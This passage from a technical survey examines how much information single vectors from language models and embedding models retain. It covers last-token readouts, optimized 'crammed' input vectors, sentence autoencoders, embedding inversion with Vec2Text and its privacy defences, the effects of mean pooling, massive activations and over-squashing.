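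On new passages of 16 tokens, the method recovered about half of the words. The word-overlap score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.64 for vectors from Gemma-7B, 0.55 for Mistral-7B and 0.48 for Llama-3.1-8B, each at its best layer. The reconstructions usually kept the kind of text but lost the details. For a list of 18 films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards, the decoder wrote about 14 films and the 80th Academy Awards.

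The overlap fell as passages got longer. For Llama-3.1-8B, it dropped from about 0.60 at 8 tokens to about 0.36 at 64. For a smaller Llama model, it dropped from 0.46 at 16 tokens to 0.30 at both 128 and 256, and some of that overlap must come from common words. The reconstructions preserved the topic better, and a language model that rated topic from 0 to 1 still gave them at least 0.68 at these lengths.

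Lack of room can't explain these losses, because 16 tokens need at most 272 bits. The scores are a lower limit on what the last vector holds, since a better decoder might recover words that this one missed. Zhao and colleagues got better results with more training data, though the gains were shrinking by 640,000 passages. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter decoder with a 72-billion-parameter one did not help.

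### Cramming 1,568 tokens into an input vector

The vectors that a model computes while reading may hold less than a vector can, so some work instead searches for the best vector for a given text. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) keeps a language model's weights fixed and places one adjustable vector at the start of its input, where a token's starting vector would normally go. Gradient descent then changes this vector until the model predicts the text that follows. The method uses no encoder, and every new text needs its own search.

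With a single vector, Llama-3.1-8B could predict more than 99 percent of tokens correctly in texts up to 1,568 tokens long. This limit was the same for old books, which the model may have seen in training, and for amateur fiction published after the model's release, so memorized books can't explain it. For random sequences of dictionary words, the limit was 792 tokens.

To separate the vector's contribution from the model's own ability to guess, Kuratov and colleagues measured the information gain

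*C* = *H*(text) − *H*(text | vector),

where *H* is the total number of bits of uncertainty that the model has about the text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was about 4,900 bits for books and 4,500 for random words. The limit thus depends mainly on how unpredictable a text is rather than on how long it is. The gain is only about 7 percent of the 65,536 bits in the vector, but at the rate for books, about 3 bits per token, a passage of 500 tokens would need only about 1,500.

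Adding vectors raised capacity almost in proportion at first. Llama-3.2-1B could reconstruct 512 tokens from one vector and 7,168 from 16. A Mamba model with 1.4 billion parameters also reconstructed 512 tokens from one input vector, so such reconstruction does not depend on attention.

Kuratov and colleagues got the figure of 1,568 tokens by giving the model the correct previous tokens at every step, even after it made a mistake. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) tested greedy decoding, in which the model writes the text by itself and always picks its most likely next token. In one set of runs on books, Llama-3.1-8B predicted 99.1 percent of tokens correctly when given the correct previous tokens, but reproduced only 0.4 percent of the text under greedy decoding. Nearly all the errors were at the first two tokens, where the model has little except the vector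 to go on, and under greedy decoding a wrong start made everything after it wrong.

In a separate comparison at 1,568 tokens, accuracy was 99.96 percent when the model was given the correct previous tokens and averaged 40 percent when it was not. The standard deviation around that average was 49 percentage points, which implies that the model reproduced most texts either almost completely or hardly at all.

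Tarasov and colleagues then changed the search to add one token at a time. They optimized the vector until the model reproduced the first token, then continued from the same vector with the second token included, and so on until they could no longer get a perfect result. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens this way without error under greedy decoding. When they also restricted the search to a space of 256 dimensions, the average rose to 1,697. These vectors therefore do have the decoding property, despite the weakness in the first experiment.

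How much one vector can hold also depends on the model that decodes it. Tarasov and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first few layers and briefly retrained it to repair the damage. It could reproduce 97 tokens from one vector with one layer, 184 with two, and 400 with four, compared with 1,438 for the full 32-layer model. Bank and colleagues pointed out that the decoder's power matters in autoencoders too.

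### Why the model can't use a crammed vector

To test whether a model can use a crammed vector, Tarasov and colleagues placed the vector for a passage in front of the passage and gave the model multiple-choice questions. Adding the vector lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 62 to 41 percent on HellaSwag, which asks for the right ending to a short passage and where guessing would give 25 percent. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy fell from 64 to 43 percent. A vector that represented the passage in a form the model could read should not have lowered accuracy. Errors in reconstruction don't explain the drop, because these figures include only vectors from which the model could predict every token of the passage correctly.

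The damage was worse when the model had to write its answers. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, accuracy fell to nearly zero because the model produced no valid answers. A random vector in the same place hardly affected accuracy, so the damage must come from something about the optimized vector beyond its being an unfamiliar input.

Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the vector steers the model toward a particular output without representing the passage's meaning in a way the model can use for other tasks. To trace the effect, they prevented later positions from attending to the vector in selected layers. When they did this in the first several layers, accuracy on HellaSwag returned to normal but the model could no longer reconstruct the text, so the early computations that make reconstruction possible also disrupt the model's other abilities. The late layers attended to the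 vector most, but blocking attention to it in any one of them changed little.

The HellaSwag and ARC-Easy prompts still contained the original passage, so those tests measure interference more directly than they measure how well the model could answer from the vector alone. The geometry of the vectors is another reason to doubt that they represent meaning. Searches with different step sizes found vectors for the same text that were far apart and nearly at right angles to each other. Tarasov and colleagues also fitted a single 256-dimensional space to 50 texts, and a smaller model could reproduce an average of 742 tokens from vectors in that space. When they kept the space fixed and searched it for vectors for 50 new texts, the average dropped to 9 tokens. An autoencoder's codes, by contrast, come from one encoder that also works on new inputs, so the distance between two codes can be informative.

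Other evidence gives some hope for a trained encoder. In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) made a model produce a whole text in one pass rather than token by token. They gave it one learned vector followed by many copies of a second one. Llama-3.1-8B produced up to 724 tokens of ordinary text with at least 99 percent accuracy. Here too, many different vectors could produce the same text, but they could be connected by simple curves along which reconstruction still worked. Mezentsev and Oseledets suggest that an encoder might learn to find such vectors directly.

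### Vectors from a sentence autoencoder

An encoder has to produce a vector from the text in one pass, rather than search for it. Montero, Pappas and Smith (2021), in *Sentence Bottleneck Autoencoders from Transformer Language Models*, built such an encoder from RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. They left RoBERTa unchanged and trained an attention step to combine its token vectors into one vector, and a one-layer decoder to rebuild the sentence from that vector. They hid part of the input during training, so the model also had to restore missing words.

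A decoder normally uses attention to take different information from the encoder at each step. With only one vector, the attention weight is always one, so the result never changes. Montero and colleagues therefore added a gate that scales each number in the vector differently at each step.

Distances between Montero and colleagues' sentence vectors matched human ratings of sentence similarity better than distances between averaged BERT vectors did, with a correlation of 0.58 against 0.46 before any training on labeled examples. Averaged word vectors from GloVe, an older method that ignores context, did almost as well, with a correlation that also rounds to 0.58. Montero and colleagues could also change a sentence from negative to positive by adding a fixed direction to its vector and decoding the result. Their model had not trained on restaurant reviews, but it did this about as well on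 them as an older autoencoder that had.

In this experiment, a vector that can be decoded can also be used, because training optimized the vectors for a decoder to read, and a single encoder produced them for all sentences. But only the new decoder learned to read them, so the experiment does not show that an ordinary language model could use such a vector in place of a prompt.

### Recovering text from embeddings

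Search engines often store text embeddings. Each is a single vector from a model trained to give similar texts nearby vectors. This training doesn't require that the text be recoverable from its vector, but Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues recovered many short texts exactly in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023).

Their method, Vec2Text, begins with a trained model that guesses the text from its embedding. It then embeds the guess, and a second model writes a corrected text using the guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings. This correction step repeats, and the best version keeps several candidate texts at each round. Morris and colleagues tested Vec2Text on 768-number embeddings from GTR-base, an open model, and 1,536-number embeddings from OpenAI's ada-002.

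| Embedding model and text length | First guess | 50 rounds | 50 rounds, several candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, 32 tokens | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| ada-002, about 32 tokens | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| ada-002, about 81 tokens | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

(The figures are the share of texts that the method recovered exactly.)

Even at 81 tokens, most of the words were right. For hospital notes cut to 32 tokens, the method recovered 89 percent of patients' full names but only 26 percent of the notes exactly.

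The corrections work because distances between embeddings show whether a guess is getting closer. When Zhao and colleagues trained the same method on last-token vectors from Mistral-7B, 50 rounds of correction brought no improvement, and word overlap stayed at 0.38. They suggest these vectors may give a less useful signal for editing. That would fit with next-token training, which does not reward a model for placing similar prompts close together.

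*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) largely reproduced the original results, with 94 percent exact recovery at 32 tokens for GTR-base and 8.1 percent at 81 tokens for ada-002. It also found that the decoder limits the results. The published decoder for ada-002, which Morris and colleagues had trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, recovered only 4.8 percent of 32-token texts exactly. A separate decoder for short texts had recovered 60.9 percent from the same embedding model. The poor results for longer texts may therefore be partly due to the decoder. The published decoder also recovered 36 percent of easy passwords and 4 percent of hard ones, so the embeddings can preserve strings with little meaning.

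More recent embedding models are vulnerable too. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied Vec2Text to texts of 60 to 80 characters, with only five rounds of correction and one candidate at a time. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 24.5 percent of general instructions and 47.4 percent of instructions about health, ignoring capitalization. Repeated phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made the health texts easier to recover. For GTR-base, the figures were 11.1 and 14.8 percent, far below the 92 percent in the original experiment, which used different texts and a much longer search.

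Vec2Text needs a new decoder for each embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a correction model that an attacker can train once, with one embedding model, and use on others, including those created later.

Small changes to an embedding can make its text much harder to recover while hardly affecting search. When Morris and colleagues added a little random noise to GTR-base embeddings, search quality fell by about 2 percent, but the BLEU score of the recovered text fell to 13 percent of its original value. Seputis and colleagues got a similar result by rounding each number in the embedding to 8 bits. On one collection of medical documents, BLEU fell from 63 to 21, while the search quality score only fell from 0.246 to 0.245. They did not retrain the decoder on rounded vectors, so an attacker who did might recover more. In these tests, search depended mostly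 on an embedding's approximate position, while Vec2Text needed the fine detail to recover the exact words.

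## What averaging the token vectors loses

Vec2Text recovered most short texts exactly from the embeddings of GTR-base, a model that averages its token vectors. This is surprising at first, because many different sets of vectors have the same average. For token vectors *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, mean pooling returns

*μ* = (1/*n*) Σⱼ *x*ⱼ.

Suppose one text has the token vectors (2, 1) and (2, 3), and another has (0, 2) and (4, 2). Both average to (2, 2), although the vectors in the second text are twice as far apart and differ in the first coordinate rather than the second. Averaging therefore loses how far apart a text's vectors are and which coordinates they differ in.

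Averaging also shrinks anything that only a few tokens carry. Suppose 3 tokens in a 300-token review express a complaint, each with the value *s* in some direction, and the other 297 have the value zero there. The mean is then 3*s*/300 = *s*/100. Multiplying by 100 would recover *s*, but in practice the other tokens' values are rarely exactly zero. If they vary independently with a standard deviation of *σ*, their average varies by about *σ*/√300 ≈ 0.058*σ*, so *s* must be nearly six times *σ* to match the noise. A readout that took the largest value in each direction would keep *s* at full size.

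Properties that most tokens share survive much better. For any direction *w*, the product *w*·*μ* is the average of the products *w*·*x*ⱼ, so a linear probe on the mean gives its average output over the tokens. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) averaged word vectors that ignore context and trained classifiers to predict properties of the sentence from the result. The classifier for the main verb's tense was right 89.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They point out that in 95.2 percent of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence.

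The average vector retains some information even about sentence length. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016) explains that averaging more words tends to produce a shorter vector, because their differences cancel. Systems that compare texts usually rescale every vector to length one, which removes this information.

### How much spread trained models lose

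The mean is a first-order statistic. The simplest thing it omits is the covariance matrix, a second-order statistic that describes how the token vectors vary around their mean:

*Σ* = (1/*n*) Σⱼ (*x*ⱼ − *μ*)(*x*ⱼ − *μ*)ᵀ.

Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how often real models give two texts similar means but different covariances. They first rescale each text's token vectors so that the mean has length one. The score for a pair of texts is then

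(1 − *d*_μ) × *d*_Σ.

*d*_μ is the squared distance between the two means, and *d*_Σ is the Bures–Wasserstein distance between the two covariances, each divided by 4. If both clouds of points are bell-shaped, the sum of the two is proportional to the work needed to move one cloud onto the other. The score ranges from 0, when averaging hides no difference in spread, to 1, when the means coincide and the spreads differ as much as possible. The two-dimensional example above scores about 0.16.

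Hara and colleagues compared all 499,500 pairs from 1,000 Wikipedia texts in 12 models. Four were general pretrained models, and the other eight were derived from them by contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes others apart.

| Pretrained model | Average score | After contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.396 | SimCSE 0.193, E5-base 0.029, GTE-base 0.018 |
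| MiniLM | 0.242 | all-MiniLM-L12-v2 0.313, E5-small 0.099, GTE-small 0.055 |
| MPNet | 0.117 | all-mpnet-base-v2 0.100 |
| nomic-bert-2048 | 0.139 | nomic-embed-text-v1.5 0.122 |

The loss fell in seven of the eight cases, sometimes to almost nothing. One pair of texts was a sentence about Virginia Woolf's novel *Night and Day* and a sentence about a Canadian man's parents. In BERT, the two means were close although the spreads differed, and the pair scored 0.618. In GTE-base, the means were far apart and the pair scored 0.024.

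Averaging loses little spread in the trained models because the token vectors of one text lie close together. Attention brings them closer by mixing information across positions, while the residual stream preserves differences between tokens. By the last layer of GTE-base, these differences are small relative to the part the vectors share. Hara and colleagues suggest that training draws the vectors together because the contrastive loss depends only on their mean, which rewards a model for putting the useful features of a text into all of its tokens, but they leave a full explanation open.

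Models with lower scores also did better on a benchmark of 41 embedding tasks (rank correlation −0.678). But there were only 12 models, four of which had no contrastive training, and much of the correlation may arise because that training improves both numbers. The score also covers only the averaging step. If all 500 token vectors of a text were identical, the score would be zero, even though the 500 vectors would hold no more information than one. The layers before the average could therefore lose a lot of detail even in models with low scores.

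### Long texts whose sentences differ in meaning

Token vectors that agree within a sentence need not agree across a chapter. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, analyze a text as *k* sentences, each with a vector *v*ᵢ of length one. The text's vector is the mean of these, rescaled to length one. Let *C*_pair be the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between two different sentences, and *C*_mean the average distance between a sentence and the text's vector. Their first theorem is

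*C*_mean = 1 − √(1 − ((*k* − 1)/*k*) *C*_pair).

The average dot product of a sentence vector with the rescaled mean equals ‖*μ*‖, the length of the mean before rescaling, so *C*_mean = 1 − ‖*μ*‖. ‖*μ*‖² is the average of *k*² dot products. Of these, *k* are of a sentence vector with itself and equal 1, and the other *k*(*k* − 1) are of different sentence vectors and average 1 − *C*_pair. Substituting the resulting value of ‖*μ*‖ into *C*_mean = 1 − ‖*μ*‖ gives the formula.

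If all the sentences have the same vector, the text's vector matches them however many there are. With a *C*_pair of 0.5, the average cosine distance between the sentences and the text's vector is 0.26 for ten sentences and never exceeds 0.29 for longer texts. If the sentences are completely unrelated (*C*_pair = 1), the average distance is 0.68 for ten sentences and 0.90 for a hundred.

Real encoders read the whole text at once rather than averaging separately encoded sentences, so Gao and colleagues joined groups of ten sentences, some consecutive and some drawn at random, and encoded each group in one pass. They tested five embedding models on scientific abstracts, two novels, essays and Wikipedia. In all 25 combinations of model and source, the group's vector tended to be farther from its sentences' vectors when the sentences differed more from one another, with rank correlations from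 0.82 to 0.99.

By their second theorem, averaging each of *n* vectors in a collection with *k* random others reduces the average distance between the vectors, and the reduction grows with *k*. The theorem is correct but weak, because the reduction is less than (1 − *S*)/*n*, where *S* is the average similarity between the original vectors, and this is negligible for 5,000 sentences. The theorem applies to distances before rescaling to unit length, and rescaling has a much larger effect. For sentences with an average similarity of 0.5, the mean of ten has a squared length of about 0.55, while the dot product of two such means is still about 0.5. Their cosine similarity is therefore about 0.5/0.55 = 0.91, and the distance falls from 0.5 to 0.09.

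To separate the effect of length from that of meaning, Gao and colleagues lengthened each sentence in a collection in three ways: repeating it, joining it to the sentences that followed it, and joining it to random sentences. They define semantic shift as the sum of the distances between consecutive sentences, multiplied by the average distance between all pairs. Repetition adds length but no shift. When they lengthened texts from scientific abstracts from one sentence to ten, adding random sentences reduced the average distance between texts about three times as much as repetition did.

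They then used 1,000 of the original sentences as search queries and checked whether the nearest text was still the one that began with the query. For the model bge-large on the abstracts, the approximate shares were:

| How the sentence was lengthened | 2 sentences | 10 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Joined to the next sentences | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Joined to random sentences | 0.72 | 0.57 |

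Length alone did almost no harm here. Gao and colleagues also write that random mixing consistently does the most damage, but in their results for ten sentences, consecutive sentences score lower. The test probably exaggerates the damage in both cases, because about ten of the joined texts contain any given sentence and only one of them counts as correct.

Search can work well with crowded vectors, as long as the right text is still closer to the query than the others. On the abstracts, the average distance between two sentences was 0.23 in e5-large and 0.87 in all-mpnet, yet Gao and colleagues describe the two models as broadly comparable in practice.

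### Whether the average contains word order

Averaging token vectors discards word order entirely if the vectors ignore context. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) gives the example of "dog chased human" and "human chased dog", which have the same average. *Iterated Integrals as Lexical Fingerprints* (2026) measured an order sensitivity of zero for plain averages. Conneau and colleagues trained a classifier on averaged word vectors to detect sentences with two adjacent words swapped. It was right 50.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 98 percent for people.

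In a transformer, swapping two words changes the token vectors. The vector at "dog" depends on its position and on what attention has brought in from "chased" and "human". The average ignores the order of the vectors, but each vector already depends on the order of the words. Without position information or a causal mask, attention would treat the text as an unordered set, and the average would be the same for every order of the tokens.

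In *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, Du and Ma (2026) shuffled texts and compared the average token vectors before and after. For T5, whose encoder has no causal mask, the cosine similarity was 0.906 when they shuffled blocks of eight words and 0.729 when they shuffled single words. For BERT, the figures were 0.890 and 0.724. For T5's context-free starting vectors, the similarity stayed near 0.90 however finely they shuffled. Averaging the same vectors in a different order would give 1, so the remaining gap must have another cause, perhaps words that split into different tokens after shuffling.

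These figures show that word order affects the average, but not that anyone could recover the order from it. The Vec2Text results are better evidence that the order can be recovered, since an exact recovery has every word in the right place. A decoder can infer some of the order from its knowledge of English. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* likewise found that much of the apparent order information in averaged word vectors came from statistics about which word usually comes first. But such statistics barely help a decoder choose between "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog".

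### A fourfold gap in recognizing authors

Among the measured results here, averaging does the most harm on a task that depends on small habits of style. In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) studied encoders trained to recognize whether the same people wrote two passages from scholarly papers. All the encoders started from ModernBERT-base (149 million parameters) and used the same data and contrastive loss. The matching passages came from different papers, and the wrong answers came from the same field, so topic helped little.

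One encoder compared the averages of the two passages. Another used late interaction, which compares the separate token vectors:

score(*a*, *p*) = Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(*a*ᵢ, *p*ⱼ).

For each token in passage *a*, this method finds the most similar token in passage *p*, then adds up the similarities. A third encoder did the same with averages of two neighboring token vectors.

| Comparison | Matching passages in the first 20 results | In the first 100 |
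|---|---|---|
| Average of the whole passage | 12.1% | 29.4% |
| Separate tokens | 48.5% | 67.8% |
| Averages of two tokens | 49.7% | 70.0% |
| E5 with averaging, not trained on this task | 16.7% | 26.9% |

Averaging two neighboring token vectors did no harm, so the loss comes from averaging over a whole passage. But each encoder was trained with its own method of comparison, so the gap between the encoders includes differences in what they learned. The encoder that used averages may also have trained poorly, since it did worse in the first 20 results than E5, which had no training on authorship.

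Kulumba and colleagues support their account with the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If *Y* is the author, *H* the full set of token vectors and *μ* their mean, then

*I*(*Y*; *μ*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *H*),

where *I* is the amount of information that one quantity gives about another. This holds for any readout, because processing data cannot add information about its source. It sets no minimum on the loss. Their example of a loss is two passages with the same function words ("the", "of", "we") in a different order, which they say averaging cannot distinguish and token matching can. This is wrong for their encoder, whose token vectors depend on position and context. The matching score also ignores the order of the token vectors, since it searches all of *p* for each maximum and the order of a sum doesn't matter. With context-free vectors, both methods would miss the difference,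 and with ModernBERT's vectors, both can register it.

A more convincing reason for the gap is dilution, as in the example of 3 tokens in 300. An unusual turn of phrase hardly moves the average of a 130-token passage, but one of its tokens can still closely match a token in another passage by the same author. In training, averaging likewise gives every token the same 1/*m* share of the correction, where *m* is the number of tokens, while matching corrects only the tokens that take part in a best match.

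In another test, Kulumba and colleagues trained probes for features such as word length and the frequency of punctuation, and accuracy hardly differed between encoders. For every encoder, the probes explained between 57.5 and 58.0 percent of the variation in average word length. They conclude that the encoders contain much the same stylistic information and that the method of comparison determines how much of it the encoders use. However, most of the features are themselves averages over the passage, and the probes read averaged token vectors, so they could not detect information that averaging removes.

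The researchers used activation patching to find where the encoders combine the evidence. They ran a passage by the wrong authors through the encoder, replaced its vectors at one layer with those of the matching passage, and checked whether this restored the correct ranking. With averaging, it did in more than three quarters of cases from layer 10 onward, but only from layer 15 with pairs and layer 16 with separate tokens. They infer that averaging forces the encoder to finish combining the evidence earlier. These layer numbers are hard to interpret, because if the replacement covers all positions, every later layer should compute what it computes for the matching passage, and the ranking should recover at any depth.

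### Early tokens in causal models

All the models in these comparisons of averaging let each token draw on the whole text. In a decoder-only model, the causal mask limits each token to itself and the tokens before it, so the average combines vectors built from different amounts of context. For "The bank of the river", the average includes a vector for "bank" computed without access to "river", which leaves open whether the word means a riverbank or a financial institution.

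The mask also gives early words more routes into the average. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) derives an upper limit on how strongly the average can respond to a change in the input vector at position *i*:

(*K*/*n*) Σⱼ *A*ⱼᵢ.

*A*ⱼᵢ is the total weight of all attention paths from position *i* to position *j*, and *K* is a constant of the model. The mask makes *A*ⱼᵢ zero whenever *j* comes before *i*. So in a 500-token prompt, the first token can affect the average through all 500 positions, but the last token can affect it only through its own. This is an upper limit on each token's influence, and the actual influence in a trained model may be much smaller.

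One remedy is to repeat the input, so that the tokens of the second copy can attend to the whole text. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) instead lets the model continue the text and averages the vectors of the generated tokens, all of which can attend to the whole prompt. These averages made better text embeddings than vectors from the prompt or the vector of any single generated token.

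### Tokens with very large values

A few tokens in many language models have vectors so large that they can dominate an average. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a value of 2,622 in a middle layer of Llama-2-7B, where the median size was 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 values in that layer were this extreme. These values always occurred in the same two of the vector's 4,096 coordinates, at the first token and at the first period or line break. They appeared at layer 2 and stayed almost constant until layer 30 of 32.

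These values carry almost no information about the text. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with their averages over other texts, the model's accuracy on five tasks stayed at 69 percent, but it fell to 37 percent when they set the values to zero. The values therefore work as constants that the model needs, and later tokens direct much of their attention to the positions that hold them. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) confirms that the values emerge abruptly within one layer. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), a single number in the input to a feed-forward network controls whether a token develops them.

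*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the first token's vector has a length of about 593, roughly 14 times that of a typical later token. These figures can be used to estimate the first token's effect on an average. Its vector was identical in all eight prompts tested, because each prompt began with the same special start token and the causal mask prevents later text from changing that token's vector.

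Suppose the other tokens' vectors have length 1 and point in unrelated directions. For two unrelated prompts of *n* tokens each, the cosine similarity of the averages is then about

14² / (14² + *n* − 1).

This gives a similarity of 0.80 for 50-token prompts but 0.28 for 500-token prompts, even though the prompts share only the start token. Real token vectors also share some directions, which would raise the similarity further.

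The simplest remedy is to leave the first token's vector out of the average. Deleting the start token from the input does not have the same effect. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) found that in Llama models, deleting it changes the attention paid to the first position only in the first two layers. After that, the token that takes its place attracts attention just as strongly. In Mistral models, the strong attention to the first position depends on the start token itself. Leaving out the first token is not enough for models such as Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, where Sun and colleagues found massive values at punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of".

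A more general remedy is to rescale every token vector to the same length before averaging, so that no token outweighs the rest. The normalization after a model's last layer has a similar effect, so the problem is worst for averages taken from middle layers. The tokens to exclude are harder to identify in hybrid models, which mix attention with layers that have a fixed-size state. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the token with the largest value changes between layers more often in these models than in ordinary transformers.

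## What keeping only the last token's vector loses

In language models not trained to produce embeddings, a plain last-token vector usually represents a text worse than the average of all the token vectors does. The model uses the last vector to predict the next token, so it isn't built to summarize the text. It also depends heavily on the end of the text and has to combine the influence of all earlier tokens. Its advantage in a causal model is that it can draw on the whole text, while the average includes early vectors that the model computed without access to what came later.

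### Search results for the two readouts

*Hierarchical Token Prepending* compared the readouts on search tasks. The scores below are for Mistral-7B, on a scale from 0 to 100. They are higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

| Task | Mean | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| ArguAna (arguments for or against a claim) | 45.66 | 10.66 |
| SciFact (papers that support or refute a scientific claim) | 42.10 | 0.35 |
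| TREC-COVID (questions about Covid-19) | 26.02 | 1.96 |
| NFCorpus (medical questions) | 9.03 | 2.64 |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 8.80 | 0.21 |

The average of the token vectors scored higher than the last token's vector on all seven tasks in the study, and in all three models. Neither performs well by the standards of a real search engine. For comparison, a version of Mistral-7B trained specifically for embeddings scored 80.92 on SciFact.

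The same paper tested the readouts on longer texts. In a standard similarity task, people rate how close two sentences are in meaning, and a readout does well if the similarities between its vectors follow those ratings. The researchers made longer texts by joining sentences from pairs with similar ratings. As the texts grew, the last token's results dropped sharply, while the average's results stayed much more stable.

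Zhao and colleagues recovered about half the words of a short passage from its last vector, so a score of 0.35 does not mean that the vector contains almost nothing about the document. But search compares vectors directly, without a trained decoder, so it works only if related texts have nearby vectors. Most documents end with a period, where the model has to predict how a new sentence begins, so documents on unrelated subjects may have similar last vectors.

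### A vector for the next word

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023) give an example of how the next word shapes the last token's vector in *Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models*. They put the sentence "A jockey riding a horse." into a prompt that asks what it means, then compared the last token's vector with the model's vectors for single words. The closest word was one like "The", which is a likely start to an explanation but has nothing to do with horses. When the prompt asked for the meaning in one word, the closest word was "Equestrian".

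One irrelevant token at the end of a text can make the last token's vector much worse at representing the text's meaning. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) tested whether embeddings could be used to identify which of two sentences was closer in meaning to a third, when the sentences had similar beginnings. Comparing Mistral-7B's last-token vectors usually gave the right answer, but it worked poorly after the researchers added one random token to the end of every sentence.

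This test doesn't separate recency bias, a tendency to give too much weight to the end of a text, from the effect of next-token prediction, though it is often taken as evidence of recency bias. A random final token also changes which word is likely to come next. *NV-Embed* (2024) and *Causal2Vec* (2025) both describe recency bias as a weakness of last-token readout, even when it uses the end-of-sequence token, as many trained embedding models do.

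### Over-squashing

In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) studied how much each input token can affect the last token's vector. They borrowed the term over-squashing from research on graph neural networks, which pass information between linked points. Over-squashing happens when information from many points has to go through a narrow part of the graph, so each point may have little effect on the result.

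In a transformer, information from one token can reach the last position by many paths. At each layer, it can stay where it is or move to a later position through attention. In a 32-layer model, the last token has only one path to its own final vector, because there is no later position to move to. The token before it has 32 paths, one for each layer at which its information could move, and the first of 500 tokens has about 10⁵⁰.

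Barbero and colleagues prove a bound of the form

‖∂*y*ₙ/∂*v*ᵢ‖ ≤ *C* Σ (over paths from *i* to *n*) ∏ (along the path) *ᾱ*ₖⱼ, with *ᾱ*ₖⱼ = *α*ₖⱼ/*β* + *δ*ₖⱼ.

*v*ᵢ is the input vector at position *i*, and *y*ₙ is the final vector at the last position. The left side is the sensitivity, the most *y*ₙ can change per unit of a very small change in *v*ᵢ. *α*ₖⱼ is the attention that position *k* pays to position *j* at a given layer. *β* is the effect of normalization, and *C* is a constant of the model. *δ*ₖⱼ is 1 if *k* and *j* are the same position and 0 otherwise, which accounts for the residual stream. Early tokens have more paths to *y*ₙ, but each path contributes only the product of its weights.

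The proof treats the attention weights as independent of the input. This makes the mathematics manageable but leaves out much of what attention does. For example, a trained model can put most of its attention on one name 400 tokens back when that name is relevant.

Barbero and colleagues also prove that the last vectors of some different prompts converge as the prompts grow. Their example is a sequence and the same sequence with its last token repeated, in a model where positional information fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, they compared strings of ones that differed by a single extra one. At a length of about 50, the difference between the vectors was near the limit of the computer's precision. The vectors may still differ in exact arithmetic, as the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies, but a model that rounds its numbers can't use such a small difference. The vectors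 for strings of varied digits converged more slowly, and a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart in a copying task.

Barbero and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5, then a leading Google model, for one digit of a long string. When the string was a zero followed by ones, the model was fairly good at giving the first digit. When it was ones followed by a zero, the model began to get the last digit wrong at a length of about 300. They attribute the difference to the larger number of paths from early tokens. A simple recency bias would produce the opposite.

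### Why both ends of a text have an advantage

The number of paths favors the beginning of a text, while the residual stream favors the end. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, analyzes both effects in a model with random weights, where each token pays roughly equal attention to itself and every earlier token. The attention weights then form a matrix *M* whose row *i* has the value 1/*i* in its first *i* places and zero after that. With a residual stream, one layer becomes

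*N* = (1 − *a*)*I* + *aM*,

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves every token in place, and *a* is the share that comes from attention. The bottom row of *N* multiplied by itself once per layer gives each token's share of influence on the last vector.

The pattern appears with three tokens and two layers. In the table, *a* = 1 means attention alone and *a* = ½ means an equal mix of attention and the residual stream. The last row is the average of the three final vectors.

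| Readout | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last vector, attention alone | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Last vector, with residual stream | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| Mean, with residual stream | 59% | 27% | 15% |

With attention alone, the first token has the most influence on the last token's final vector. Adding the residual stream gives the last token a direct route to that vector, which leaves the middle token with the least influence. Averaging all the tokens' vectors, instead of keeping only the last, shifts influence back toward the beginning of the prompt.

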